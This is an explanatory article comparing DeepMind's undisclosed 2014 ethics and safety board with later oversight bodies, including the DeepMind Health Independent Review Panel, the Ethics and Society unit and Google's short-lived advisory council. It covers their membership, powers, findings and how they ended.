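# DeepMind's 2014 ethics and safety board compared with later DeepMind and Google oversight bodies

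## The ethics and safety board promised when Google bought DeepMind in 2014

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google has owned since January 2014. Its founders agreed to the sale on condition that an ethics and safety board would oversee their most powerful technology. Google accepted, but neither company has ever disclosed who sat on the board or what it did. The board had, at least on paper, a bigger job than any of the three public bodies that followed. DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel reported on DeepMind's medical work in 2017 and 2018. DeepMind launched its Ethics and Society unit, a research group, in October 2017. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days in the spring of 2019.

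Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and a game designer, founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Shane Legg, a researcher he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from his school days. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, which few others were trying to do at the time. The investor Peter Thiel provided £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. Elon Musk bought a stake later, after Hassabis suggested to him that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there.

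### The conditions of the sale

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that he came to see a sale as unavoidable once the large technology companies began bidding for AI researchers. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an article in the Economist's magazine 1843, reports instead that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games, but Hassabis sold because Google's money and computing power would get him to AGI sooner. On either account, the founders gave up the safeguard they believed in most and attached conditions to the sale to make up for it.

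The sale of DeepMind came with two conditions. The first was a promise about weapons and surveillance, which Metz and colleagues describe as a ban on using any DeepMind technology for military purposes. The second was that an independent board of technologists and ethicists must oversee DeepMind's AGI technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a larger payout but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and offered $650 million (Hodson gives the price as $600 million).

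The founders turned down money to get the board, which is decent evidence that they were serious about oversight. It is much weaker evidence of Google's commitment, because how much Google conceded depends on what the board could do, and accounts of its powers disagree.

### What the public heard

The public learned about the board from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in the week of the purchase that Google would set one up. Other outlets repeated the report while the price and terms were still unclear. SelfAwarePatterns' *As artificial intelligence grows, so do ethical concerns* (2014) quotes one such story. There was no official explanation, so people speculated about the board's purpose. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what worried DeepMind enough to insist on a board. They pointed out that Google had bought seven robotics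 companies the previous December, one of which held contracts with the US military, but they allowed that it might all be about better search results.

Later in 2014, Hassabis was still setting up the board, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, which drew on an MIT Technology Review profile of him. In January 2016, he said the board had convened, but he did not name any of its members.

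Suleyman said in 2015 that he wanted to publish the board members' names, but he still did not give them when asked at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in late 2016. The fullest account of his answers here is Nature World News (2016), which is secondhand and loosely worded, so the details deserve some caution. Suleyman described the board as only "one component of the whole apparatus" of oversight. He said it focused on fully general learning systems and on risks that were decades away. Google was assembling a team of academics, policy researchers, economists and lawyers to work on nearer-term problems, but only three or four people were doing this work at the time.

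The interviewer also asked what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight. Suleyman replied that he had said the same thing to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He did not dispute the premise, which suggests that Google chose the members, or at least made the final decision. His reply also suggests that he, one of the three people who had demanded the board, was unhappy with how its members were chosen.

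In January 2017, the Guardian asked about the board and got no answers. That October, DeepMind announced its Ethics and Society unit, and reporters explained that this was not the body Google had promised. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), citing the Guardian, added that the older board's members and discussions remained a mystery.

### The meeting at SpaceX

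Details of the board's work came out years later, and most of them concern a single day. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the meeting, report that the board first met on 14 August 2015. The meeting took place at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in a conference room just outside his office.

This does not quite match Silicon Republic's report that the board met in early 2016. The likeliest explanation is that Hassabis spoke about the board in January 2016 and later articles mistook the date of his remark for the date of the meeting. A second meeting that winter would also explain the discrepancy, but no account describes one.

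Walter Isaacson calls the body a "safety council" in his biography of Musk, which TIME excerpted in 2023, and says that Page agreed to create it with Musk as a member. According to Isaacson, the council met only once, at SpaceX, with Page, Hassabis, Google's then chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attending. Musk came away thinking that the council was worthless.

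The founders had made an independent board of technologists and ethicists a condition, but the five known attendees do not fit that description well. Page and Schmidt ran the company the board was meant to oversee, and Hassabis ran the laboratory. The two outsiders, Musk and Hoffman, were technology investors. The "few others" may have included an ethicist, but nobody has named one.

Musk was an odd choice of overseer. At the end of 2013, he and the investor Luke Nosek had tried to raise the money to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and Musk had told Hassabis on a Skype call that Page should not control the future of AI. At a party for Musk's birthday in July 2015, he and Page argued late into the evening about whether AI would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for siding with humans over digital forms of life. They stopped speaking soon afterwards. The board met about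 a month after the party.

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a book on Hassabis and DeepMind whose blurb advertises unprecedented access, also reports that the SpaceX meeting reached no conclusions, which is unsurprising given the quarrel that summer. In Mallaby's account, Musk's time as an overseer ended when he founded OpenAI, a rival laboratory, later that year. Musk had dined with Sam Altman, his future co-founder, a few weeks after the party, so he may have been planning a competitor around the time he hosted the meeting. Hoffman also later sat on OpenAI's board.

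Other outside board members could have posed the same problem as Musk. In 2015 few people outside the AI laboratories took AGI seriously, and those who did and had the standing to question Page were often people who might want to build it themselves. Giving them access to DeepMind's plans would have meant showing those plans to potential competitors. Google could have addressed this by appointing academics or former officials who had no laboratory of their own. If it did, it has not said so publicly.

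### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson's 2019 article describes a far stronger board. According to a person familiar with the transaction, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the acquisition. It gave an "Ethics Board" control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. The deal also kept Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. The source insisted that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology and was not a cosmetic concession. A second source, close to both companies, said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

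Hodson describes a panel with a legal claim on the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make, while Isaacson and Mallaby describe an inconclusive meeting. These accounts could both be true, though they seem hard to reconcile. If the board had power only over AGI, it had nothing to decide in 2015, and a meeting that decided nothing didn't breach the contract. Suleyman's remark that the board was looking at risks decades away supports this reading.

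An obvious weakness of such an arrangement is that someone has to decide when AGI has arrived. AI systems have become more general gradually, so there may be no single release that clearly triggers the contract. Hodson does not report who would make the decision. If Google made it, the company could keep control by never declaring that AGI had arrived. If the board made it, its members would have needed to follow DeepMind's research closely for years beforehand, which they could not have done in a single meeting.

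With its founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman on the board, DeepMind would have had protection from Google, but it is less clear that the board would have protected anyone from DeepMind itself. The founders saw little difference between the two kinds of protection because they believed that their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build the technology. Someone who doubted that would want members independent of both companies.

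Hodson's account of the contract's terms rests on one anonymous source, who seems to have thought well of the contract, and nobody has published the text. The board's full membership is unknown, as is whether it ever met again. Isaacson says it did not, while Metz and colleagues speak only of a "first" meeting. Hodson's sources spoke of the board in the present tense in 2019, so at least some people close to DeepMind believed it still existed four years after the SpaceX meeting. Neither company has announced that the board ended.

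### Project Mario

The founders' attempt to replace the board is perhaps the best evidence that it did not satisfy them. Mallaby describes their plan, called Project Mario, for a new board that would govern DeepMind itself. The plan was also called 3-3-3 because the board would have three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's holding company since 2015) and three from outside both.

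On a board of nine that decides by simple majority, DeepMind's three members would have needed at least two of the independents to outvote Alphabet's three, and Alphabet would have been in the same position. The independents would therefore have held the deciding votes in any dispute between the two companies, and the outcome would have depended on who appointed them. Suleyman had already raised the question of appointments with Page about the 2014 board.

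The negotiations went on for years and produced a term sheet (a summary of a deal's main points, normally written before a binding contract) in 2016 and another in 2018. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected to the plan, and it collapsed. His objection is understandable because Alphabet would have kept paying for a laboratory that it could no longer direct without the consent of outsiders.

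Google was paying a great deal to keep DeepMind running. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, by Hodson's figures, and spent £200 million on staff alone. It billed £54 million that year to other companies in the Alphabet group. A laboratory that depends so heavily on its owner's money cannot easily threaten to leave. But Hassabis had the loyalty of several hundred researchers, many of whom felt closer to him than to Google and might have gone to Facebook or Apple if he had walked out. That loyalty was enough to keep the talks going through two term sheets, but not to secure an agreement.

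In 2021, The Wall Street Journal described the outcome as a failed bid by DeepMind for autonomy from its parent. Mallaby links the same struggle to the 2014 promise and presents it as a dispute over who should oversee AGI, as well as how much freedom a subsidiary should have. The two versions are compatible, and the founders probably wanted both things. Hodson's account is harder to reconcile with them, because if the Review Agreement had already given DeepMind firm legal control of its AGI technology, it is not obvious why the founders would have spent years asking for a new board. Perhaps they wanted power over the systems that came before AGI, or perhaps the agreement was weaker than Hodson's source believed.

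### Hassabis's verdict, and his change of role

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis no longer thinks that safety depends on governance structures, and believes that having a say in decisions does more. The history of the 2014 board gives him some support. Its best-known outside member left to start a competitor, its one documented meeting settled nothing, and its formal powers, if it had any, depended on an event that had not happened. Someone who runs the laboratory sees the systems as they develop and can slow or redirect the work without calling a meeting. DeepMind's present arrangements are closer to this idea. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an internal AGI Safety Council under Legg, a founder and the unit's chief AGI scientist.

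The promise about military use is a fair test because Hassabis was in charge throughout. He ran DeepMind from the sale onwards, and in 2023 became chief executive of Google DeepMind, which Google formed by merging the laboratory with Google Brain. By April 2025, after Google had revised its AI Principles, the promise no longer held, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the militaries of the United States and Israel. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him whether he had compromised in order to build AGI. Hassabis said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, and that other people's open models had made much of the technology available to everyone anyway.

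In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's months of trying to get the company to keep its commitment against supporting killer robots. The former employee appealed to senior people known for their concern about AI ethics, and nearly all declined to act.

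This does not show that Google overruled Hassabis, since he defended the change in public and may have come to agree with it. But in that case, the seat protects only what the person in it still wants to protect. The founders had asked for a written promise in 2014 so that protection would not depend on anyone's later opinion. That promise also failed, even though Perrigo describes it as part of a contract.

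On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and handed over his day-to-day operational responsibilities. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains notes to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, sets out the division of work. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, now runs Google DeepMind as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. He oversees frontier research and the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Hassabis advises him and the other leaders, and works with Pichai on strategic and global questions about AGI.

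It is debatable how much influence Hassabis lost. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, also saw the company formalizing a shift already under way, but at a bad time, when the next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left for competitors. Pichai still listens to Hassabis, and on the largest questions that may matter more than his formal position. But Hassabis no longer has direct authority over the people who build the models. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he can advise Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to hold it back, but they can decline.

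He still supports some formal oversight. In a 2026 statement discussed in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he called for a standards body within the US government, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. It would govern every company that builds frontier models and have vulnerabilities dealt with before and after release. This is compatible with his verdict if he meant only boards inside a company, which its owner can ignore or outlast.

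In his August note, Hassabis also told his staff that he felt AGI was close. According to Hodson, creating AGI would put the technology under the Ethics Board's control. Neither Hassabis's note nor Pichai's mentions such a board.

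## DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind founded its medical division, DeepMind Health, in February 2016, a month after Hassabis said the 2014 board had convened. It announced a panel of outside reviewers for the division at the same time. Unlike the 2014 board, this panel had publicly named members and published its findings.

The division's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, sudden kidney damage with few early symptoms. DeepMind built it with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), after doctors there approached the company. Streams took its alerts from a standard NHS England algorithm and involved no AI. By 2018 the division also had three research projects applying machine learning to eye scans, radiotherapy planning and mammograms.

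### How the panel worked

Suleyman chose the nine reviewers himself. In his introduction to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), he said he had listed the fields he wanted covered, then looked for people with a reputation for integrity who would "yell at us". The members elected Julian Huppert, a former MP who ran a policy forum at a Cambridge college, as chair. The others were the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge, the Lancet's editor Richard Horton, Mike Bracken, Martin Bromiley, Elisabeth Buggins, Donal O'Donoghue, Matthew Taylor and Sir John Tooke. None of them had worked with Suleyman before.

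The reviewers signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some persuading to accept this. The reviewers could speak to the press at any time. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and they hired the experts without asking for its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget to cover it. Their only fixed duty was to publish an annual report.

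DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016, only two months before New Scientist ran a critical feature on the Royal Free project. The Science Media Centre, which briefs British journalists, dates the invitations to June 2016, after the feature. DeepMind's later statement that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism" (DeepMind, 2017) is therefore a stretch. Perhaps it did most of the recruiting after the announcement. In any case, a company that only wanted to limit the damage would hardly have needed to let its critics talk freely to the press.

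The panel could make recommendations and publish, but it could not force DeepMind to do anything. DeepMind could ignore the panel, though doing so would cause it some embarrassment.

The panel also depended on DeepMind for money and members. The reviewers were unpaid at first, as a sign of independence, but the workload proved too heavy for those whose employers would not donate their time. They considered asking a charitable foundation to pay them, but thought people might ask why a third party wanted to save DeepMind the expense, so they preferred a fee from the company. In *Independent Reviewers*, its reply to the 2017 report, DeepMind Health accepted a figure of £6,157 a year, the standard pay of a non-executive director in the NHS. A year later the panel still described its members as unpaid.

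The second annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) sets out fuller terms that the panel had agreed with DeepMind. Reviewers would give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that it could respond. The restriction was modest, but in 2017 reviewers had been free to speak without notice.

The rule on appointments mattered more. The chair and a DeepMind Health representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI, a post Suleyman held, would make the final decision. Suleyman had complained to Larry Page about how Google chose the 2014 board, and he now had the same power over a panel that reviewed his own division. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society had suggested open applications in 2017. There is no sign that Suleyman abused his position, and his first nine choices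 were independent-minded. But a successor less tolerant of criticism could have filled the panel with friends without breaking any rule.

### The Royal Free data

In October and November 2015 the Royal Free sent DeepMind confidential, identifiable records of 1.6 million patients, covering five years, so the company could test Streams. The hospital had signed the original agreement with Google UK Ltd, not DeepMind. After the press criticism, the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced the agreement in November 2016 with a more detailed contract.

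The reviewers called the use of this data the most important question they faced. They commissioned an opinion from Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, and DeepMind let him see the contracts without redactions. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, an organisation that handles data on someone else's instructions. The Royal Free was the data controller, which decides what happens to the data and is legally responsible for it. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence, but he thought the company had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data.

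In the same week, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it provided the records. IT Pro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* contrasted this ruling with the panel's more lenient finding. The two findings are consistent, though, because the Commissioner ruled against the hospital and Wainman was asked about DeepMind. Both the Commissioner and Wainman treated the Royal Free as the data controller.

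The panel criticised the original agreement as unclear. But it had no role in reviewing the hospital, so once its lawyer had decided that any breach was the hospital's responsibility, it declined to comment further on whether the patients had been wronged. More access to DeepMind would not have brought that central question within the panel's remit.

A later audit by the law firm Linklaters found that the Royal Free's use of Streams was lawful but needed some improvements. Computer Weekly took this to mean that the data-sharing deal was lawful. But the Commissioner's 2017 ruling was about the testing before the app was fully in use, and the audit does not seem to overturn it.

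The panel's own questioning also had gaps. At the press briefing for the 2017 report, Burbidge said that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, and DeepMind had to correct her afterwards, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*. That was probably a slip, since the panel's report is correct on this point. More worryingly, the reviewers had not asked DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free data had changed. Huppert thought the company had started with ambitions for AI and backed away from them when it saw the state of NHS records, but he called this his interpretation. The head of a data protection professional body pointed out that none of the nine reviewers specialised in the field.

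The reviewers did better when they could send in a specialist. First Base Technologies spent two weeks testing the app, the servers and the data centre, and found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium severity. The medium-severity vulnerability allowed any user logged into certain servers to alter some of the files. DeepMind replied that this posed no material risk because it tightly controlled those logins, but agreed to fix it. Other experts found that clinicians could not use the screen in surgical gloves, and that DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce a new system into a hospital.

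### The 2018 report

In its second year, the panel wrote 12 principles for any health technology company, to give itself a standard for judging DeepMind. Several are predictable, such as protecting privacy, keeping data secure and publishing evidence that products work. Others go further and cover how a company does business. It should not extract excessive profits from the public sector, should encourage competitors into the market, and should obey the spirit as well as the letter of the law, "including taxation".

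DeepMind agreed to be judged by the principles, but it assessed itself against each one. Its answer on the legal principle, for example, described the company's legal, clinical safety and information governance teams but left out tax.

The reviewers' main concern was that nobody outside DeepMind Health could tell how it planned to make money, since it was charging little or nothing for its early work. The panel had seen contracts that restricted what DeepMind could do with the data, and found no plan to sell it or use it for advertising. The reviewers considered whether DeepMind might instead aim to make its profits abroad, build Alphabet's reputation, bring customers to Google's cloud storage, or simply do good. The company had discussed its thinking with them in detail but had not decided on a business model, and they urged it to say publicly what it proposed.

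The reviewers also worried that hospitals could become locked into DeepMind's systems, even when something better or cheaper came along. They were partly reassured because Streams used an open standard for exchanging health data, and DeepMind planned to build many of its features as modules that a hospital could replace with another supplier's.

The panel found it harder to be reassured about Alphabet. DeepMind Health had promised on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but the mammogram project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel thought the cloud was secure and that the promise was probably meant more narrowly. It asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant, because some readers would think the company had already broken its word.

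### What DeepMind changed

DeepMind acted on much of what the panel recommended. It published its contracts with the hospital trusts in Taunton and Yeovil, following the panel's advice to make publication a firm policy. This is not the best example of the panel's influence, because DeepMind Health had already published three contracts by the time it replied to the 2017 report, and the panel's advice turned that existing practice into a commitment.

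The changes to Streams are better evidence. DeepMind added a warning that appears when a phone loses its signal. It also replaced a yes/no button, which the panel's experts considered ambiguous, with three choices, one of which keeps an alert in the inbox until someone deals with it. Public engagement changed the most. DeepMind set up a user group of more than 50 patients and carers and held a day-long meeting to draw up a set of values. The panel's outside assessor, Simon Denegri, thought this made the company a leader in its field.

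The panel was perhaps too lenient on security. It wrote in 2018 that DeepMind had dealt with the vulnerabilities, and saw no need for another audit that year. DeepMind's response, printed just above, lists several of the fixes as "planned", including one delayed by software that other people maintained. The flaws were minor, but the panel had asked for all of them to be dealt with.

DeepMind did much less to address concerns about its relationship with Google. In 2017 the reviewers complained that the company explained the relationship poorly to the public, and in 2018 they found the explanation still missing. DeepMind could redesign a button or convene a patient group on its own authority, but the panel's next request required it to say what Alphabet would do in five years' time, which it could not do.

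### Promises that outlast their makers

In June 2018 the Independent Review Panel asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law would still apply in either case, but the panel was mostly interested in the ways DeepMind had gone further than the law required, and it asked, "could this all be ended?" It recommended that the company look for ways to ensure that its public commitments, including those that were not legally binding, would still hold after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

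Dominic King, who helped lead the division, replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He promised more clarity about the "binding legal frameworks" behind its NHS work, and wrote that hospitals kept full control of their data and DeepMind could use it only on their instructions. This was true and important, but the panel had already taken the contracts into account and was asking about matters outside them. King did not say how a voluntary promise could hold under a new owner or boss, and his post does not mention Google or Alphabet.

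He may not have been able to say more. DeepMind's founders were still negotiating with Alphabet over Project Mario, their plan for a board to govern DeepMind itself, and the medical division was unlikely to secure independence that the whole company had failed to get. But DeepMind could have taken the smaller step of writing its promises about Google into the hospital contracts, so that they would bind anyone who took over the contracts.

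On 13 November 2018, five months after the report, DeepMind announced it was transferring the division to Google. The London team of more than 100 people would come under Google Health, a new unit in California run by David Feinberg, who had led a large American hospital group. The transfer brought about both of the panel's hypothetical cases, a decision by the owners and a change of leadership.

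Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University and longstanding critic of the project, thought DeepMind had broken its promise. In a Financial Times article that the trade association BIIA reprinted, she argued that the company had spent two years promising never to connect people's health data with Google, and that such a promise was worthless without a contract. A DeepMind spokeswoman had told Digital Health, for *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*, that patient data would never be "linked to Google products or services". Huppert, who by then had stepped down as chair, told the Financial Times that the data remained under the strict control of the hospitals and that this would not change.

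They were talking about different protections. Huppert was relying on the contracts, which restricted what anyone could do with the records. The transfer alone is not evidence that Google merged those records with its other data. But Streams was about to become a Google product, so the promise would hold only if read narrowly. Patients who had taken it to mean that Google would stay separate from Streams had good reason to feel misled.

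The panel was one of the voluntary commitments it had worried about. DeepMind had no legal obligation to create it, and nothing obliged Google to keep it.

### Why it ended

On the day of the transfer, a company spokesperson told the Financial Times that the panel had been a governance structure for DeepMind Health "as a UK entity" and was unlikely to be right for a division joining a global effort. A person close to the situation told the newspaper that the panel would be wound up.

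This argument has some merit, since nine people with a budget of £50,000 and a background mostly in British public life were not equipped to oversee a worldwide health business. But that is a reason to enlarge the panel or add others. British hospitals were still going to use Streams, and the panel had written in June that its principles should apply across the world. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* (2019) notes that Google had talked of restructuring the panel before disbanding it, so the company had apparently seen an alternative.

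In 2019, soon after Google abandoned its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, The Wall Street Journal reported that reviewers had clashed with the company over their access to information, whether their recommendations should be binding, and DeepMind's independence from Google. Huppert disputed the claim about access. Techzine, drawing on the Journal's reporting, adds that several members were unhappy about the move of Streams to Google and felt that it had happened behind their backs.

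The complaint about independence fits the 2018 report well, but the complaint about access is harder to reconcile with the two annual reports, which both praise DeepMind's openness. The reviewers may have been too polite to complain in print, or access may have worsened after June 2018, when Huppert's term as chair was ending and three new members were replacing Bracken, Bromiley and Horton. If it did, Huppert and the unhappy members might both be right about the months they knew. Either way, the disputes alone do not explain why the panel ended. It had operated without binding powers since 2016, but in November 2018 the authority to decide its future changed hands.

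Mallaby's book on Hassabis gives a third explanation, which puts more of the blame on the reviewers. Google co-founder Sergey Brin thought that outsiders on such bodies serve their own reputations, and Mallaby takes a similar view of the panel. On this view, a reviewer with no stake in the company's success gains little by praising it, while public criticism of Google makes him look fearless. As evidence, Mallaby quotes part of a sentence from the 2018 report, in which the panel found it "hardly surprising" that people questioned the motives of a company so close to Google.

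The rest of the report does not support this. The sentence comes from a passage about public opinion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of a vast number of Facebook users. On the next page the reviewers addressed the suspicion that DeepMind had an undisclosed profit motive or a hidden agenda, and wrote, "We do not believe this to be the case". They commended the company for promising to publish its algorithms, and thought it was setting a high standard in making Streams easy to use. In 2017, while newspapers were covering the Royal Free affair, they had published a legal opinion that largely cleared DeepMind, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were trying to make a name for themselves at Google's expense.

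Brin's view has some support. Suleyman had chosen the members partly for their reputations, and since they worked unpaid, reputation was most of what they stood to gain. Their principles covered tax and the living wage, which had little to do with patient data, and they made "no apology" for wanting to raise standards at other companies too. An executive might reasonably have found that presumptuous. But concern for their reputations also gave them a reason to be accurate and fair, and they knew the public would have no reason to trust them if they became "uncritical cheerleaders".

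Before it dissolved, the panel was supposed to publish one more report on the lessons it had learned and how companies could set up such panels better. Engadget and Techzine both mentioned the plan in 2019. No copy can be found, and the report seems never to have appeared.

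## DeepMind's Ethics and Society research unit, launched in 2017

DeepMind launched its Ethics and Society unit on 3 October 2017, three months after the Information Commissioner's ruling against the Royal Free. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) connected the two events and suggested that an in-house ethics team could steer DeepMind away from misusing its technology. Temperton (2017) reported in Wired UK's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* that the unit had been in development for 18 months. This puts its beginnings in about April 2016, so the ruling cannot have been the original reason for it. The wider controversy may still have played a part, since New Scientist published its critical feature on the Royal Free project around that time.

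### Staff, fellows and principles

The unit started with about eight staff, and DeepMind planned to have about 25 within a year. Its leaders were Verity Harding and Sean Legassick. Harding had led public policy for Google's European business, according to SiliconANGLE, and had earlier advised Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of Britain. Legassick was a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy, according to AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group*.

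Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, gave the unit two aims: to help people who build technology put ethics into practice, and to help society "anticipate and direct" the effects of AI. It would conduct and fund research with people from the humanities, social sciences and civil society. International Business Times UK listed privacy, the economic effects of automation, and the management of AI's risks among the planned subjects. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* added algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons, and reported nine partnerships with other research institutions.

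Six outside fellows agreed to advise the unit without pay. DeepMind's *2017* (2017), a review of the company's year, names five of them: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines; the climate specialist Christiana Figueres; the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs; and James Manyika, who chaired the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Most of them were experts in fields other than building AI. Their expertise suited a unit studying the technology's effects on society much better than it would have suited a body inspecting DeepMind's systems.

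The unit also adopted five principles, developed with the fellows, other academics and civil society. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* and Silicon Republic both list them: AI should bring social benefit, and the unit's research should be rigorous, open, interdisciplinary and collaborative. Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind Launches AI Ethics Research Unit* says rigour included peer review and critical feedback, and TechCentral.ie's *Google’s DeepMind launches ethics unit* says openness extended to funding arrangements.

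Of the unit's five principles, only social benefit concerns the technology DeepMind was building, while the other four are about how to do research. The review panel's 12 principles, written the following year, are about how a company should behave.

### Whether it was an oversight body

The launch post gives the unit no power to inspect DeepMind's systems or to delay or stop a project. Reporters understood that its researchers would work in parallel with DeepMind's product developers and would not help build the products. The fellows were even further removed from decisions because they advised the unit, not the company's management.

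DeepMind described the fellows' role modestly. Legassick and Harding valued them for their expertise and "diversity of thought", and said the principles would guarantee the "social accountability of our work", which seems to mean the unit's research. They also hoped to challenge assumptions, "including our own". SiliconANGLE reported that the unit would also write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work, which was the closest it came to oversight. But guidelines that a company's staff write for their colleagues depend on management to enforce them.

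The Guardian pointed out that the unit was not the board promised in 2014, and Suleyman did not claim it was. He told Temperton that the older board was for general intelligence, and that DeepMind had always planned to try other ways of exploring the ethics of AI. He also said the board had some outside members and had been "reasonably successful". That assessment is hard to reconcile with Project Mario, since the founders were then negotiating with Alphabet for a different board.

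The unit's openness made the older board's secrecy more conspicuous. Silicon Republic reported that Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch responded to the launch by calling on DeepMind to name the board's members. The unit's research was on other subjects, so publishing more of it would not have met her demand.

On this evidence, the Ethics and Society unit was a research group with eminent advisers. DeepMind never gave it the job of overseeing the company, so it would be unfair to judge it for failing to do so. The risk was that other people would assume it had that job, as they easily could, judging by SiliconANGLE's suggestion that the unit might prevent another episode like the Royal Free. The review panel had no binding powers either, but it could read DeepMind's contracts, send in security testers and publish what they found. The launch post does not give the fellows a budget, a right to see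 documents or a duty to report.

### What the unit produced

DeepMind promised to publish all of the unit's research online in full, and expected the first papers in 2018. DeepMind's *Safety and Ethics*, a later, undated web page, summarises the unit's work without mentioning any papers. The unit may still have written some, since the page was an introduction for the general public, but the omission suggests that DeepMind saw public discussion as a large part of the unit's job.

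One early project was a series of public lectures for 2018, which the Royal Society (2017) announced with DeepMind the day after the unit's launch. The speakers were to discuss how AI might affect people's daily lives and how companies and public institutions should respond. DeepMind also supported the RSA, a British charity, in holding citizens' juries on AI ethics, in which members of the public hear evidence and then deliberate. At the 2017 Wired Live event, DeepMind held a session on algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons with Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, campaigners from Human Rights Watch and Article 36, and members of the British armed forces.

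The web page also mentions the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group that DeepMind helped to found. The partnership was already running when the unit began, so the unit had no part in founding it.

These projects probably did some good. A citizens' jury can raise worries that an engineer would not think of, and few companies would invite both soldiers and arms campaigners to the same discussion. But the projects were about AI in general. The same web page gives an example of DeepMind ruling something out, its pledges against lethal autonomous weapons, but presents these as commitments by the company, not decisions of the unit.

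The unit's record on funding is less impressive. On its page, DeepMind reports "unrestricted financial grants to several universities" but names no university and gives no amounts. It may have published the details elsewhere, but if not, it fell short of its own principle of openness about funding. The word "unrestricted" is somewhat reassuring because it means that DeepMind did not tell the researchers what to study or conclude. But a university that hopes for another grant may still be less critical of the donor, and an unrestricted grant is harder for outsiders to spot because no particular study need name the donor. Readers can only account for this possible bias if they know who received the money.

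### How the unit faded

It is unclear when the unit ended or whether DeepMind formally closed it. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in an online directory, marks the project as "put to rest" and links to an August 2019 copy of its web page. This is weak evidence because the entry gives no reason for the closure and gets the founding year wrong.

The unit's name was still in use after the launch publicity had died down. The notes to DeepMind's podcast episode *AI for everyone* link to the unit and recommend an exhibition that ran until October 2020. The latest use of the name may be in DeepMind's undated job advertisement *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, which was online by April 2024. The advertisement gives the employer's name as DeepMind, so it may well date from before the 2023 merger that created Google DeepMind.

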